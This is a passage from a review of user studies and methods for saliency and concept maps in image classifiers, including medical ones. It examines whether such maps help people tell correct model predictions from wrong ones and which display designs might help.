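Wrong predictions lowered the geneticists' accuracy by about as much with maps as without, so the maps didn't reduce the harm or clearly increase it. Both groups became more accurate overall only because the software was right on two thirds of the faces. If it had been right on half of them and the geneticists had reacted the same way, accuracy would have fallen by about one point without maps and three points with them.

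The geneticists with maps gained more confidence than those without when the software was right and lost more when it was wrong, though the researchers caution that the standard errors are large. On the nine faces with subtle features, however, accuracy fell by 8.3 points with maps and 2.3 points without. On the nine easier faces, both groups gained about 14 points. The researchers suggest that when software is poor at detecting a subtle feature, its maps may miss the feature too.

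They also examined two faces on which the groups had reacted very differently. One child had Noonan syndrome, and the software was right. The map highlighted the eyes, whose downward slant an expert on the team called a classic sign of the syndrome. The geneticists with maps improved more on this face and became more confident.

The other child had Kabuki syndrome, but the software gave an 89.5% probability to 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. Its map clearly highlighted the eyebrows, which can be distinctive in people with Kabuki syndrome. Accuracy fell in both groups, and fell further in the group with maps. The expert suspected that many clinicians don't know about the eyebrows, so the highlighting may have distracted them or made them doubt the correct diagnosis. The expert also thought the child's nose resembled that of someone with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome.

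This case fits the first route only loosely. Nobody tested which property of the eyebrows the software used, or whether it used them. The geneticists with maps were also less confident in the wrong diagnosis than those without, so the map may have contributed to errors without creating false confidence. The researchers picked this face from 18 because the groups differed so much on it, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference.

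The region scores are closer to concepts than a bare label map is, but they identify only a location, such as "eyes", and not a property, such as "down-slanting eyes". The researchers suggest naming such properties, and mention concept bottleneck models as one way to do it. With a concept such as "unusual eyebrows", the geneticists might have learned why the eyebrows mattered, but it could also have misled them if the model had scored it for the wrong reason.

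### Convincing maps for the wrong bird

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can tell a map for the right answer from maps for wrong ones. It consisted of 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The studies tested four kinds of explanation on the usual bird photographs, and two of the four on everyday photographs from ImageNet as well. Ramaswamy and colleagues later used the same framework for their scene experiment.

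In the main task, participants saw one photograph with four explanations, each for a different candidate answer, and had to pick the correct answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the candidates' names so that participants could not rely on knowledge of birds.

Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible bird species picked the correct species 71.2% of the time when the network was right. When the network was wrong, they did so only 26.4% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. When asked instead which species the network had predicted, they were right 53.6% of the time, even for its wrong predictions. The maps therefore gave people some idea of what the network had predicted, but no usable sign that the prediction was wrong.

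Concept maps always come with a name, but a name may not help people judge a prediction. On the everyday photographs, Kim and colleagues ran a second version in which they told participants what the photograph showed. With Grad-CAM, the share of correct choices changed from 51.2% to 49.2% when the network was right and from 30.0% to 27.2% when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that the name led people to prefer maps that covered the object neatly, which is a poor guide to whether a prediction is correct.

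These maps explained predicted labels, and how far the result applies to concept maps depends on how easily people can judge the concept themselves. Few people can tell whether a small brown bird is a Bewick's wren, but anyone can see whether its crown is brown, so a map for an obviously absent colour should fool hardly anybody. A concept such as "plaque" in a skin photograph takes judgement, so viewers are in much the same position as HIVE's participants were with the birds.

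Two of the explanations in HIVE resemble concept maps more closely. The ProtoPNet network learns ten small image patches, called prototypes, for each bird species. Given a new photograph, it finds the region most similar to each prototype, marks it with a heatmap to show the user what looks alike, and adds up the weighted similarities to score the species. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether one of them is present in the photograph. A prototype is much like a discovered concept, but it is represented by an example image instead of a name.

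Kim and colleagues simplified both displays and asked participants how similar each prototype was to the region matched with it. Their ratings showed little relation to the networks' similarity scores. The correlation was 0.06 for ProtoTree, and two rank correlations for ProtoPNet were negative (−0.25 and −0.52) but not statistically significant. A network could therefore count a prototype as present, and mark its location, where people saw no particular resemblance. This is the best evidence in HIVE for the second route, because the marked part was absent as far as people could tell.

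### Is any explanation enough?

HIVE is best known for another task, in which participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The table shows how often they believed the prediction.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
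| Grad-CAM, everyday photographs | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, everyday photographs | 66.0% | 64.4% |

(BagNet is a network that scores small regions of the image separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the actual calculation.)

On average, participants believed 71% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions, which they attribute to confirmation bias.

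The figures don't establish that the explanations caused the trust, because no group judged predictions without them. With the names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging, so HIVE compared its results with guessing. But people may trust predictions because they assume a computer is usually right. Someone who ignored the explanations and answered "correct" two thirds of the time would believe 67% of the right predictions and 67% of the wrong ones, which is not far from the result for Grad-CAM on birds. HIVE does show that these explanations were of little use for telling right predictions from wrong ones.

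ProtoPNet did best in this respect, with a gap of almost 20 points. The task may explain this, since participants first had to rate the similarity of each prototype. They spent an average of 13.6 minutes on the ProtoPNet studies, about twice as long as on the Grad-CAM studies.

Participants' preferences offer better evidence that people value an explanation for its own sake. At the end, they stated how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the one with explanations. They wanted an extra 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk use, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one, such as self-driving cars. They had already seen their own scores, which were lower than several of them had expected. The explanations hadn't given them a way to check the model, although it can be reasonable to want one when a lot is at stake.

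Other studies offer similar but inconclusive evidence. In the TCAV caption experiment, people who misread the maps were often very confident. The first melanoma study, which did include a round without explanations, found only an uncertain rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses.

Many professionals also dislike saliency maps, so simply seeing one is less likely to persuade them. On a scale from −2 to 2, the geneticists who saw maps rated the usefulness of the software's probabilities at 0.54 but that of the maps at −0.44, and more than a third gave the maps the lowest possible rating. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026), saliency maps received the lowest average satisfaction score of all the displays. One surgeon objected that a map shows where the AI is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions".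 In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), specialists in reading X-rays disagreed with an AI's heatmaps 45.8% of the time and agreed completely 22.2% of the time.

However, wrong predictions can mislead even users who have a low opinion of the maps. The geneticists rated the maps as useless, but their accuracy still fell by 20 points when the software was wrong.

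### A heatmap before the diagnosis

Most studies show the map and the prediction together, so they can't separate the effects of the two. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) showed the map before the prediction. In the study, 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers each assessed three examinations, drawn at random from 21 sets of X-rays of hands, arms and elbows. For each image, participants said whether anything was wrong, then saw a Grad-CAM map and answered again. After the last image of a set, they learned whether the AI had found a pathology and how certain it was. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and the researchers wanted to see how people cope with a poor system.

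| Average accuracy | No AI | After the map | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Pathology present, students | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Pathology present, radiographers | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |

When there was a pathology to find, the map lowered accuracy by about 8 points averaged over the two groups (p = 0.015), and the students accounted for most of the fall. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 3.5 points after participants saw the map and by another 1.3 after they saw the AI's diagnosis, so most of the loss came before they knew what the AI had predicted. Neither of these two changes was significant.

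The likely cause of this is confusion over what the map meant. It can't be trust in a wrong prediction, since participants hadn't seen one yet. A bright patch on a wrist could mark a suspected fracture or a place the AI had checked and found normal. Rainey and colleagues suggest the maps were too coarse. Students said the map had changed their minds 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for radiographers.

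People can report less trust in an AI and still abandon a correct answer because of it. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust in the AI fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers, though 16 of the 94 participants dropped out before the last rating. Yet when the AI was wrong, seeing all of its output lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points and radiographers' by 4.3.

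The order was the same for everyone, so the final gain may partly come from participants having seen every image in the set. Over 40% of them also used a mobile phone, where a hairline fracture is easy to miss. The study showed label maps without their labels. A concept map has a caption, so it shouldn't cause the same confusion unless the display includes maps for concepts the model scored as absent. Viewers then have a similar difficulty working out what the bright patch stands for.

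### Maps that should have given the model away

The maps discussed so far looked more or less sensible. A map that highlights something obviously irrelevant, such as the ruler beside a lesion, should be more useful, because it gives the user a reason to ignore the score.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this expectation with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. They assessed two patients without AI and then six with an AI model's predictions. About half of the clinicians, randomly chosen,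 also saw heatmaps.

For three of the six patients, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age but presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps therefore marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

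Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from there.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Each clinician made nine judgements with the biased model, so a fall of 11.3 points means about one extra error per person. The heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have slightly increased the loss or prevented more than half of it. According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have.

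Jabbour told the outlet that the team had made the maps obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice. The trial doesn't show why so few did. Some may not have looked at the maps, and others may have assumed the AI could detect something in the bones that they couldn't. The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and were not radiologists, who might have understood the maps better. They also answered an online survey with no patient in front of them.

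The heatmaps were label maps, but the result probably also applies to concepts with an obvious location. Clinicians know that pneumonia affects the lungs, so a "pneumonia" map on the spine is obviously misplaced. A concept map for "fluid around the lungs" would be no more obviously misplaced there. The trial is therefore a reason not to rely on users to catch misplaced concept maps. It is also evidence against the third route, at least in its strong form, because adding an explanation to a bad prediction did not measurably increase how many people accepted it.

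Another experiment with doctors found little effect from maps either way. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review counts this among only eight studies in its field with a low risk of bias.

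Users who learned to reject predictions with odd maps would also reject some correct ones. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) blurred a photograph of a person with a fish. A network trained to cope with blur still predicted the correct answer, "fish", with 94% confidence, but its Grad-CAM map had moved away from the fish to irrelevant parts of the picture. A user who relied on the map would have rejected a correct answer. This effect isn't specific to label predictions, so an unfocused photograph of a lesion could also shift a concept map.

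### Boxes around suspected tumours

Some evidence suggests that marking a location helps people resist wrong advice. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer, and the radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan.

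The radiologists read the first round without AI. In the other three they saw a result, "normal" or "abnormal", that supposedly came from an AI program. The researchers had made up the results so that they could control the errors. They labeled four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. In one round, the radiologists believed that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that someone would delete it. In the last round, they again believed that the result would stay in the file, and a box marked the suspicious area. Six radiologists took part, but the researchers excluded one who had realized that the story was false.

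The table shows the radiologists' error rates on the 12 images with wrong results, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers without follow-up (4 images) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Healthy patients sent for a scan (8 images) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

With boxes, the radiologists missed fewer of the cancers that the AI had called normal (20.7% against 33.0%, p = 0.04). But five people judging four images make only 20 decisions, so the difference is two or three decisions. More importantly, a box appeared only when the result was "abnormal", so none of these four images had one, and the boxes can't have helped by showing where the cancer was. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which left them more for searching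 the supposedly normal ones. That is possible, but the round with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time, so familiarity with the images could also explain the improvement.

The eight healthy patients are the more direct test, because a box did appear in their cases, marking a tumour that didn't exist. The radiologists recommended a scan in 80.5% of these cases, compared with 86.0% when they saw the word "abnormal" without a box. The paper's summary lists this as a benefit of boxes, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.19). Still, the box didn't appear to make the false alarm more convincing than the word alone, which is evidence against the second route.

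The boxes in this study were drawn around invented findings, so they are neither concept maps nor label maps and don't reflect any model's reasoning. But to a user, a box around a suspected tumour looks much like an outline labelled "black dots", so the study has some bearing on how experts react to a neat mark in the wrong place. It is less relevant to real saliency maps, which are blurrier and can spread over half the image.

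### Telling people what the model can't do

Users who don't notice errors by themselves could be warned in advance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a preregistered experiment with hypotheses and an analysis plan published beforehand. Each of 418 people from the UK judged 15 predictions from a model that distinguishes melanomas from nevi. The screen always showed a melanoma score, a score for the model's reliability on this kind of image, and a label map made with integrated gradients.

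The five groups differed only in their introduction. The first saw no example predictions, the second saw examples on which the model was confident, the third saw examples on which it was unconfident, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's scores and the map.

The warning did not make people more sceptical. On a scale from 0 to 100, the warned group rated their trust in individual predictions at an average of 73, against 67 in the group without examples, a statistically significant difference. Ventura and colleagues conclude that disclosing limitations affects how well trust matches performance. But the fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same kind of examples without the warning, and that difference was only about two points and not significant.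 The extra trust may therefore come from having seen more of the system. On a general questionnaire about trust in the AI, the groups did not differ after the researchers adjusted for how readily people trust such systems in general.

Participants also didn't get better at judging when to trust the model over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, because they never learned the true diagnoses and so couldn't find out when the model had been wrong.

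The researchers found that average trust in every group was close to the share of correct predictions that participants had seen. But this can happen even if nobody recognises a single error. If the model is right 70% of the time, a person who rates every prediction 70 has an average trust that matches its accuracy, yet trusts its wrong predictions as much as its correct ones. The researchers also sorted the cases into five packages of differing quality, which explained far more of the mismatch between trust and performance than the introductions did. They take this as a sign that people noticed the quality of the predictions, but the same pattern would appear if everyone always answered 70, because the model's accuracy, and so its distance from 70, changes from package to package.

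Because every participant saw a map, the experiment can't show whether maps increase trust in wrong predictions or whether a warning counteracts that effect. A warning about a concept model could be more specific than a general remark about blurred photographs. For example, users could learn that "brown crown" and "pointed wings" tend to rely on the same pixels, so they would at least know which maps to doubt.

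## Do better-placed maps or other displays serve users better?

Warning users about a misplaced map still leaves it on the screen. Since 2025, several groups have tried to correct the map, either by building location into the concept prediction or by penalising the model in training when its map misses the part the concept names. Others have replaced the map with a drawing or a highlighted region. Most of this work measures where the map falls, and none of it reports whether users' decisions became more accurate.

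### Scoring concepts region by region

An ordinary concept bottleneck model reduces the image to a list of scores and leaves the map to other software. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, describe SALF-CBM, which keeps a separate value for each region. It learns these values from CLIP, a network that rates how well a text fits an image. For each training photograph, software draws a red circle at one of 49 positions on a 7×7 grid, and CLIP compares the circled picture with every concept name. Repeating this at all positions gives a coarse target map for each concept. SALF-CBM then learns to reproduce the target maps from the features F(p) that an ordinary network computes at each position p:

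m_j(p) = w_j · F(p)

The weights w_j for concept j are the same everywhere in the image. Pooling the 49 values of m_j gives the concept score, and a weighted sum of the scores gives the task label. Nobody has to label concepts or draw outlines.

In a test on 4,276 photographs with outlined objects, the maps reached an intersection over union of 58.3%, compared with 53.3% for Grad-CAM and 55.8% for the best older method. But for this test Benou and Riklin Raviv trained a version whose concepts were whole-object phrases such as "An image of a goose", so the result doesn't show whether a map for "curved beak" would find the beak. The red circle also leaves the rest of the photograph visible, so CLIP's rating for a circle on the head may partly reflect the wings.

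SL-CBM, the model that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, propose, also computes a map S_j for each concept from the features at each position. It adds these maps up, using the weights that the concepts have for the label:

S_label = Σ_j w_j S_j

Suppose "wings" has a weight of 2 for the label "plane" and "horns" has a weight of −1. Where the two concept maps have values of 0.6 and 0.2, the label map has a value of 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1. A user can trace a bright spot on the label map back to the concepts behind it. Unlike in a B-cos network, however, the sum doesn't account for the label exactly, because SL-CBM computes its concept scores by combining the maps with a summary of the whole image. A score can therefore depend on information that its map doesn't show.

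Zhang and colleagues tested SL-CBM on RIVAL-10, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs in which people have outlined attributes such as horns and tails. The table compares it with CSS, an earlier model that uses the same image network.

| Concept maps on RIVAL-10 | CSS | SL-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Share of the marked area inside the outline | 39.3% | 44.6% |

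The SL-CBM paper concludes that its model locates concepts better than earlier models, but SL-CBM did slightly worse than CSS on the usual measure, intersection over union. It did better only on the share of marked pixels that fall on the concept, which a map can raise by marking fewer pixels. If a horn covers 2,000 pixels and the map marks only 100 of them, that share is 100%, while intersection over union is 5%. SL-CBM's training penalises spread-out maps, which favours it on this second measure. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the mapping method, because the maps for CSS came from Grad-CAM and those for SL-CBM came from the model itself. Both models were well ahead of two post-hoc concept bottlenecks, which reached 4.7% and 6.2%.

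### Penalising a misplaced map

Better concept labels may not be enough to place a map accurately. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares per-class and per-image labels on the CUB bird photographs. With per-image labels, the maps were less biased towards the head and landed closer to the right body part. But their score for telling nearby body regions apart rose only from 0.519, near chance, to 0.569.

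A more direct remedy is a loss on the map, a training penalty that depends on where the map falls. The melanoma system of Chanda and colleagues used one. A simpler version needs only a box around the named part, which object-detection software can draw:

L = max(0, average saliency outside the box − average saliency inside + 0.5)

The penalty disappears once the average saliency inside the reference box exceeds the average outside by 0.5. Developers who fine-tuned a concept model with this loss show one picture in which the overlap with the box rose from 0.111 to 0.580. That gain is atypical, since in two other pictures the overlap rose only from 0.294 to 0.368 and from 0.150 to 0.176. When they fine-tuned all the concepts of a bird model, the ratio of saliency inside the boxes to saliency outside rose only from 1.22 to 1.26, and label accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.3%. Fine-tuning only "black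 head" raised the ratio more, from 1.25 to 1.60, and accuracy barely fell.

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses no boxes in training. Instead, it cuts each image into patches and uses CLIP to find the concepts that best fit each patch. Guided by these matches, the model learns a prototype, or typical pattern of features, for each concept. The similarity between the prototype and each patch serves as the target map, and the loss penalises the difference between this target and a map computed much as in Grad-CAM. If CLIP matches a concept to the wrong patch, the model learns the wrong location for that concept.

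A related error is taking evidence for a concept from the wrong object. For example, "head: streamlined front profile" could fit a fish or a person in the same photograph. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* describes a model that also groups image regions by object, so that it can suppress evidence from the wrong one.

*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains, with a model called EA-CBM. The model's concept score is the average of its concept map, and a training loss rewards positive values inside an outline of the named part and penalises them outside. The model needs these outlines only during training. On six image collections, EA-CBM beat the best of twelve earlier models by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points on the Concept Trustworthiness Score. Despite its name, this score measures only localisation, by checking whether a window at the map's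 peak hits the annotated part. Experts' outlines are expensive, but EA-CBM was still ahead by 3.4 to 29.3 points with concept labels and outlines for just 5% of the training images.

### Does the model rely on the place the map marks?

A loss on the map rewards a model for highlighting the right place, but the model can do this without using what is there. Yan and colleagues point out that the features at one position may contain information from elsewhere in the image, as they do in a transformer.

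Suppose a hypothetical model has one map cell over a bird's head and one over its wing. Its early layers copy the wing's shape into the features of the head cell, and the model computes its "brown crown" score from that copy. The map is bright on the head and dark on the wing, so it overlaps perfectly with the crown. If brown crowns and pointed wings always occur together in the training images, the score is also right every time. Yet the score stays at 1 when the head is covered and drops to 0 when the wing is covered.

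EA-CBM's training includes a penalty for this. Software blurs out the named part in one copy of the image and a different part of similar size in another copy. If Δ_named and Δ_other are the resulting changes in the concept's raw score, the main term of the penalty is

ln(1 + e^u), with u = 0.25 − (Δ_other − Δ_named)

For the invented model, Δ_named is 0 and Δ_other is −1, so u is 1.25 and the penalty is 1.50. For a model that used the crown, the two changes would be reversed and the penalty would be 0.39. Comparing two parts of the same image also separates the effect of losing the crown from the disturbance that any hole causes. Yan and colleagues report that removal tests support the claim that the scores now respond more selectively to the named part. But a test that fills the holes the same way as in training would favour their model, because it was trained on such images.

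Jeon and colleagues also set every pixel in the named part's box to zero and measured how far the concept score fell. They use this deletion test alongside overlap because overlap describes only the map, whereas deletion shows whether the prediction depended on the region. They conclude that their model passes both tests. But they did not delete a comparison region, so some of the fall may come from blanking out pixels rather than from losing that particular part.

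To test SL-CBM, Zhang and colleagues masked each image with its concept map and measured how far the label's probability fell, rather than the concept's score. The average drop was 3.7% for SL-CBM and 7.3% for CSS. This suggests that the marked areas are enough to recognise the animal or vehicle, but not that the score for "horn" depends on the horn. The post-hoc models, whose maps were the worst placed, lost only about 0.6%, perhaps because their maps covered so much of the image that masking removed little. Zhang and colleagues prefer another measure, the average gain in the label's probability, on which SL-CBM came first.

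Zhang and colleagues also tried interventions on bird photographs, using software to replace up to 110 concept predictions with the recorded values. SL-CBM's labels improved, but those of the other two models got worse. They attribute the improvement to better localisation. But SL-CBM had also predicted far more concepts correctly before any correction (83.7%, compared with 69.4% and 59.2%), which explains the improvement at least as well. Changing a concept score tests how the model gets from concepts to the label, not which pixels it used to predict the concepts.

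The same is true of SALF-CBM, which lets a user change a concept in just one region of the image. Benou and Riklin Raviv demonstrate this on a traffic light that the model had labelled "parking meter". They increased "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in the region of the lights, and the model then labelled it correctly. This single case shows that the control works, but they already knew the answer and chose two concepts linked to it, so it doesn't show that a user would find the right correction. Neither the main SALF-CBM experiments nor the reported results for the box penalty include a test that removes the named part from the image.

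### Auditing one concept at a time

A developer can also run removal tests on a finished model. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this and tries it on 40 photographs of the retina. The tool divides an image into about seven regions, blackens different combinations of them in 50 copies, and records how each concept's score changes. It then trains a simpler model to predict the change from the list of blackened regions, which shows the regions that affected the score.

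The audit covered two systems, one that outlines structures in the eye and a language model that answers questions about the image. The results for blood vessels in ten of the photographs show that a system can have better-placed regions but depend less on the vessels. The regions that mattered were classified correctly as vessel or non-vessel 74% of the time for the outlining system and 55% for the language model. But the language model's score followed the removal of vessels more closely, with a correlation of 0.60 (p = 0.007), compared with 0.50 (p = 0.09) for the outlining system.

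Ten images are too few to establish which system is better, and the audit's results were unstable. When the blackened copies were weighted differently, the language model's 55% fell to 5%. Reliability also varied between concepts within one system. Adding a hospital logo to the photographs barely changed the outlining system's explanations for the optic disc in three of the four collections, but greatly changed those for blood vessels. Mollapour and colleagues therefore recommend auditing each concept separately.

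Researchers can change a feature instead of blacking it out. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for concept bottleneck models, includes synthetic images with small edits to single attributes. If an edit turns a brown crown blue, the score for "brown crown" should fall. Editing avoids leaving a hole in the image, but the test is reliable only if the editing software doesn't change the rest of the bird.

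### What users were asked

Benou and Riklin Raviv ran a user study that tested the concept scores rather than the maps. For each of 20 concepts, 25 people saw the five photographs with the highest scores. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the photographs had something in common and whether the concept's name described it. SALF-CBM received significantly better ratings than an ordinary network whose outputs were named by software. This is evidence that SALF-CBM's scores match its concept names. Because nobody saw a map, the study can't show whether people would find the maps useful or notice a misplaced one.

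*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) compares displays, including its own, which replaces the saliency map with a line drawing. The model recognises facial expressions from concepts such as "nose wrinkler" and "jaw drop". To make the drawing, software computes a Grad-CAM map for each concept, merges the maps by importance and uses the result to choose lines from the photograph. It then adjusts 24 strokes until the drawing matches both the photograph and the name of the predicted expression.

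In the main experiment, 176 people each saw 72 images for between 33 and 167 milliseconds. Each image was a photograph, a saliency map alone, a photograph masked by the map, a plain outline of the face, a sketch made without concepts, or a SketchXplain drawing. Participants then chose one of six expressions and up to three facial movements. At 33 milliseconds, they named the model's predicted expression more often from a SketchXplain drawing than from the photograph (p = 0.007), and the plain outline also did better than the photograph. With more time, the photograph did best. At every duration above 33 milliseconds, people recalled more of the model's concepts from SketchXplain than from any other display except the photograph (p < 0.0001). Saliency maps alone did worst on both measures.

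The maps were at a disadvantage because a bright blob on an empty background doesn't show where the mouth is. Masking the photograph with the map helped, though people still recalled fewer concepts than with SketchXplain. A more serious limitation is that the experiment measured whether people agreed with the model's label. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether people could spot the model's errors. The software pulls each drawing towards the predicted expression, so if the model mistakes a sad face for an angry one, the drawing may look angrier than the photograph. That would raise both agreement and over-reliance. The researchers describe the drawings as a rationalisation of the prediction, not a record of the model's calculations.

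In interviews about skin lesions, ten people without clinical training each judged 15 to 20 photographs with different displays laid on top. The concepts were asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and large diameter. One participant said the saliency map was too blurred to show the border. A photograph masked by the map misled the same person, because the grey mask made the lesion's colour look uneven. A sketch made without concepts cut one lesion in half, which another participant took as a possible sign of asymmetry.

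Participants found SketchXplain's lines closer to the lesion and to the four concepts, although one said they took longer to understand than a simple outline. Another said the disconnected lines helped him confirm that a border was irregular. But the software draws with separate strokes and could leave gaps along a smooth border too, so the gaps may not indicate irregularity. The researchers conclude that SketchXplain better supported confident judgements, but they report no diagnostic accuracy for any display.

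*HuTCH*, by Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, describes a system meant to teach volunteers to identify pollinators. A network first classifies the insect in a photograph as a bee or a wasp. The software then searches for hair on a bee or the narrow "pinch-waist" on a wasp. It divides the image of the insect into many overlapping rectangles, measures how well the network's activations for each one match the concept, and highlights the best matches.

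On 120 photographs, the highlighted areas overlapped with an expert's marks by 0.275 to 0.309, depending on how many rectangles the software combined. Areas chosen from a saliency map overlapped by 0.155 to 0.209. But the saliency map explained the label, so it would not necessarily mark the feature an expert would teach. Mirhaji and colleagues say the method can teach learners, but they did not test it with any.

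Faithfulness to the network matters less in a lesson than in a diagnosis, because a beginner wants to know where the bee's hair is, not how the network recognised the bee. But errors matter more in a lesson, because a beginner can't spot them. If the network mistakes a wasp for a bee, HuTCH searches the wasp for hair and highlights whatever most resembles it.

### What a designer can take from this

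The photograph should stay visible with the map, though studies have only partly tested this with users. In the SketchXplain experiment, people read a masked photograph better than a map alone, and in the interviews about faces they generally found maps without the photograph unhelpful. But an overlay can add a feature that isn't in the photograph, as the grey mask did on the skin lesion. A button that removes the overlay would let users check for this. Chanda and colleagues suggested one for heatmaps and outlines, but none of these studies compared displays with and without it.

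No user study has compared a display that shows maps only for concepts that pass a localisation check with one that shows every map, so the case for filtering is an inference from other evidence. A developer could measure how well the maps for each concept overlap with experts' outlines on a set of images, and switch off those that do little better than chance. The developer should also compare maps of different concepts in the same image, as the playing cards show, and then run a removal test, as the invented head-and-wing model shows. The reason to do this before release is that obviously misplaced heatmaps gave clinicians no measurable protection in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues.

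The suggestion to print the score beside each map, so that scaling can't hide weak evidence, is also an inference. Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Heatmaps*. For each discovered concept, they show a description, boxes where it appears, and a bar for its importance to the label. They did not test the display with users. Their deletion tests removed concepts inside the model rather than pixels, so the tests support the importance bars but not the boxes.

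The evidence for limiting the number of concepts is better, though it comes from displays without maps. In the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people recognised a smaller share of the concepts when the list was longer. It is plausible to infer that the same holds for maps, since each map adds another picture to inspect. A short list need not make the model worse. On a collection of 200 skin images, the model of Hossain and colleagues used an average of two of its ten concepts and ranked a random melanoma above a random nevus about 96% of the time. But the test set had only about 30 images.

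Warnings about unreliable locations have the weakest support. The general warning that Ventura and colleagues tested did not make users more sceptical. A warning attached to one concept, such as "location uncertain" next to "brown crown", may work better, but this is an inference. If a concept has failed the localisation check, it is probably safer to leave out the map, keep the score and state that the model can't show where the score came from.
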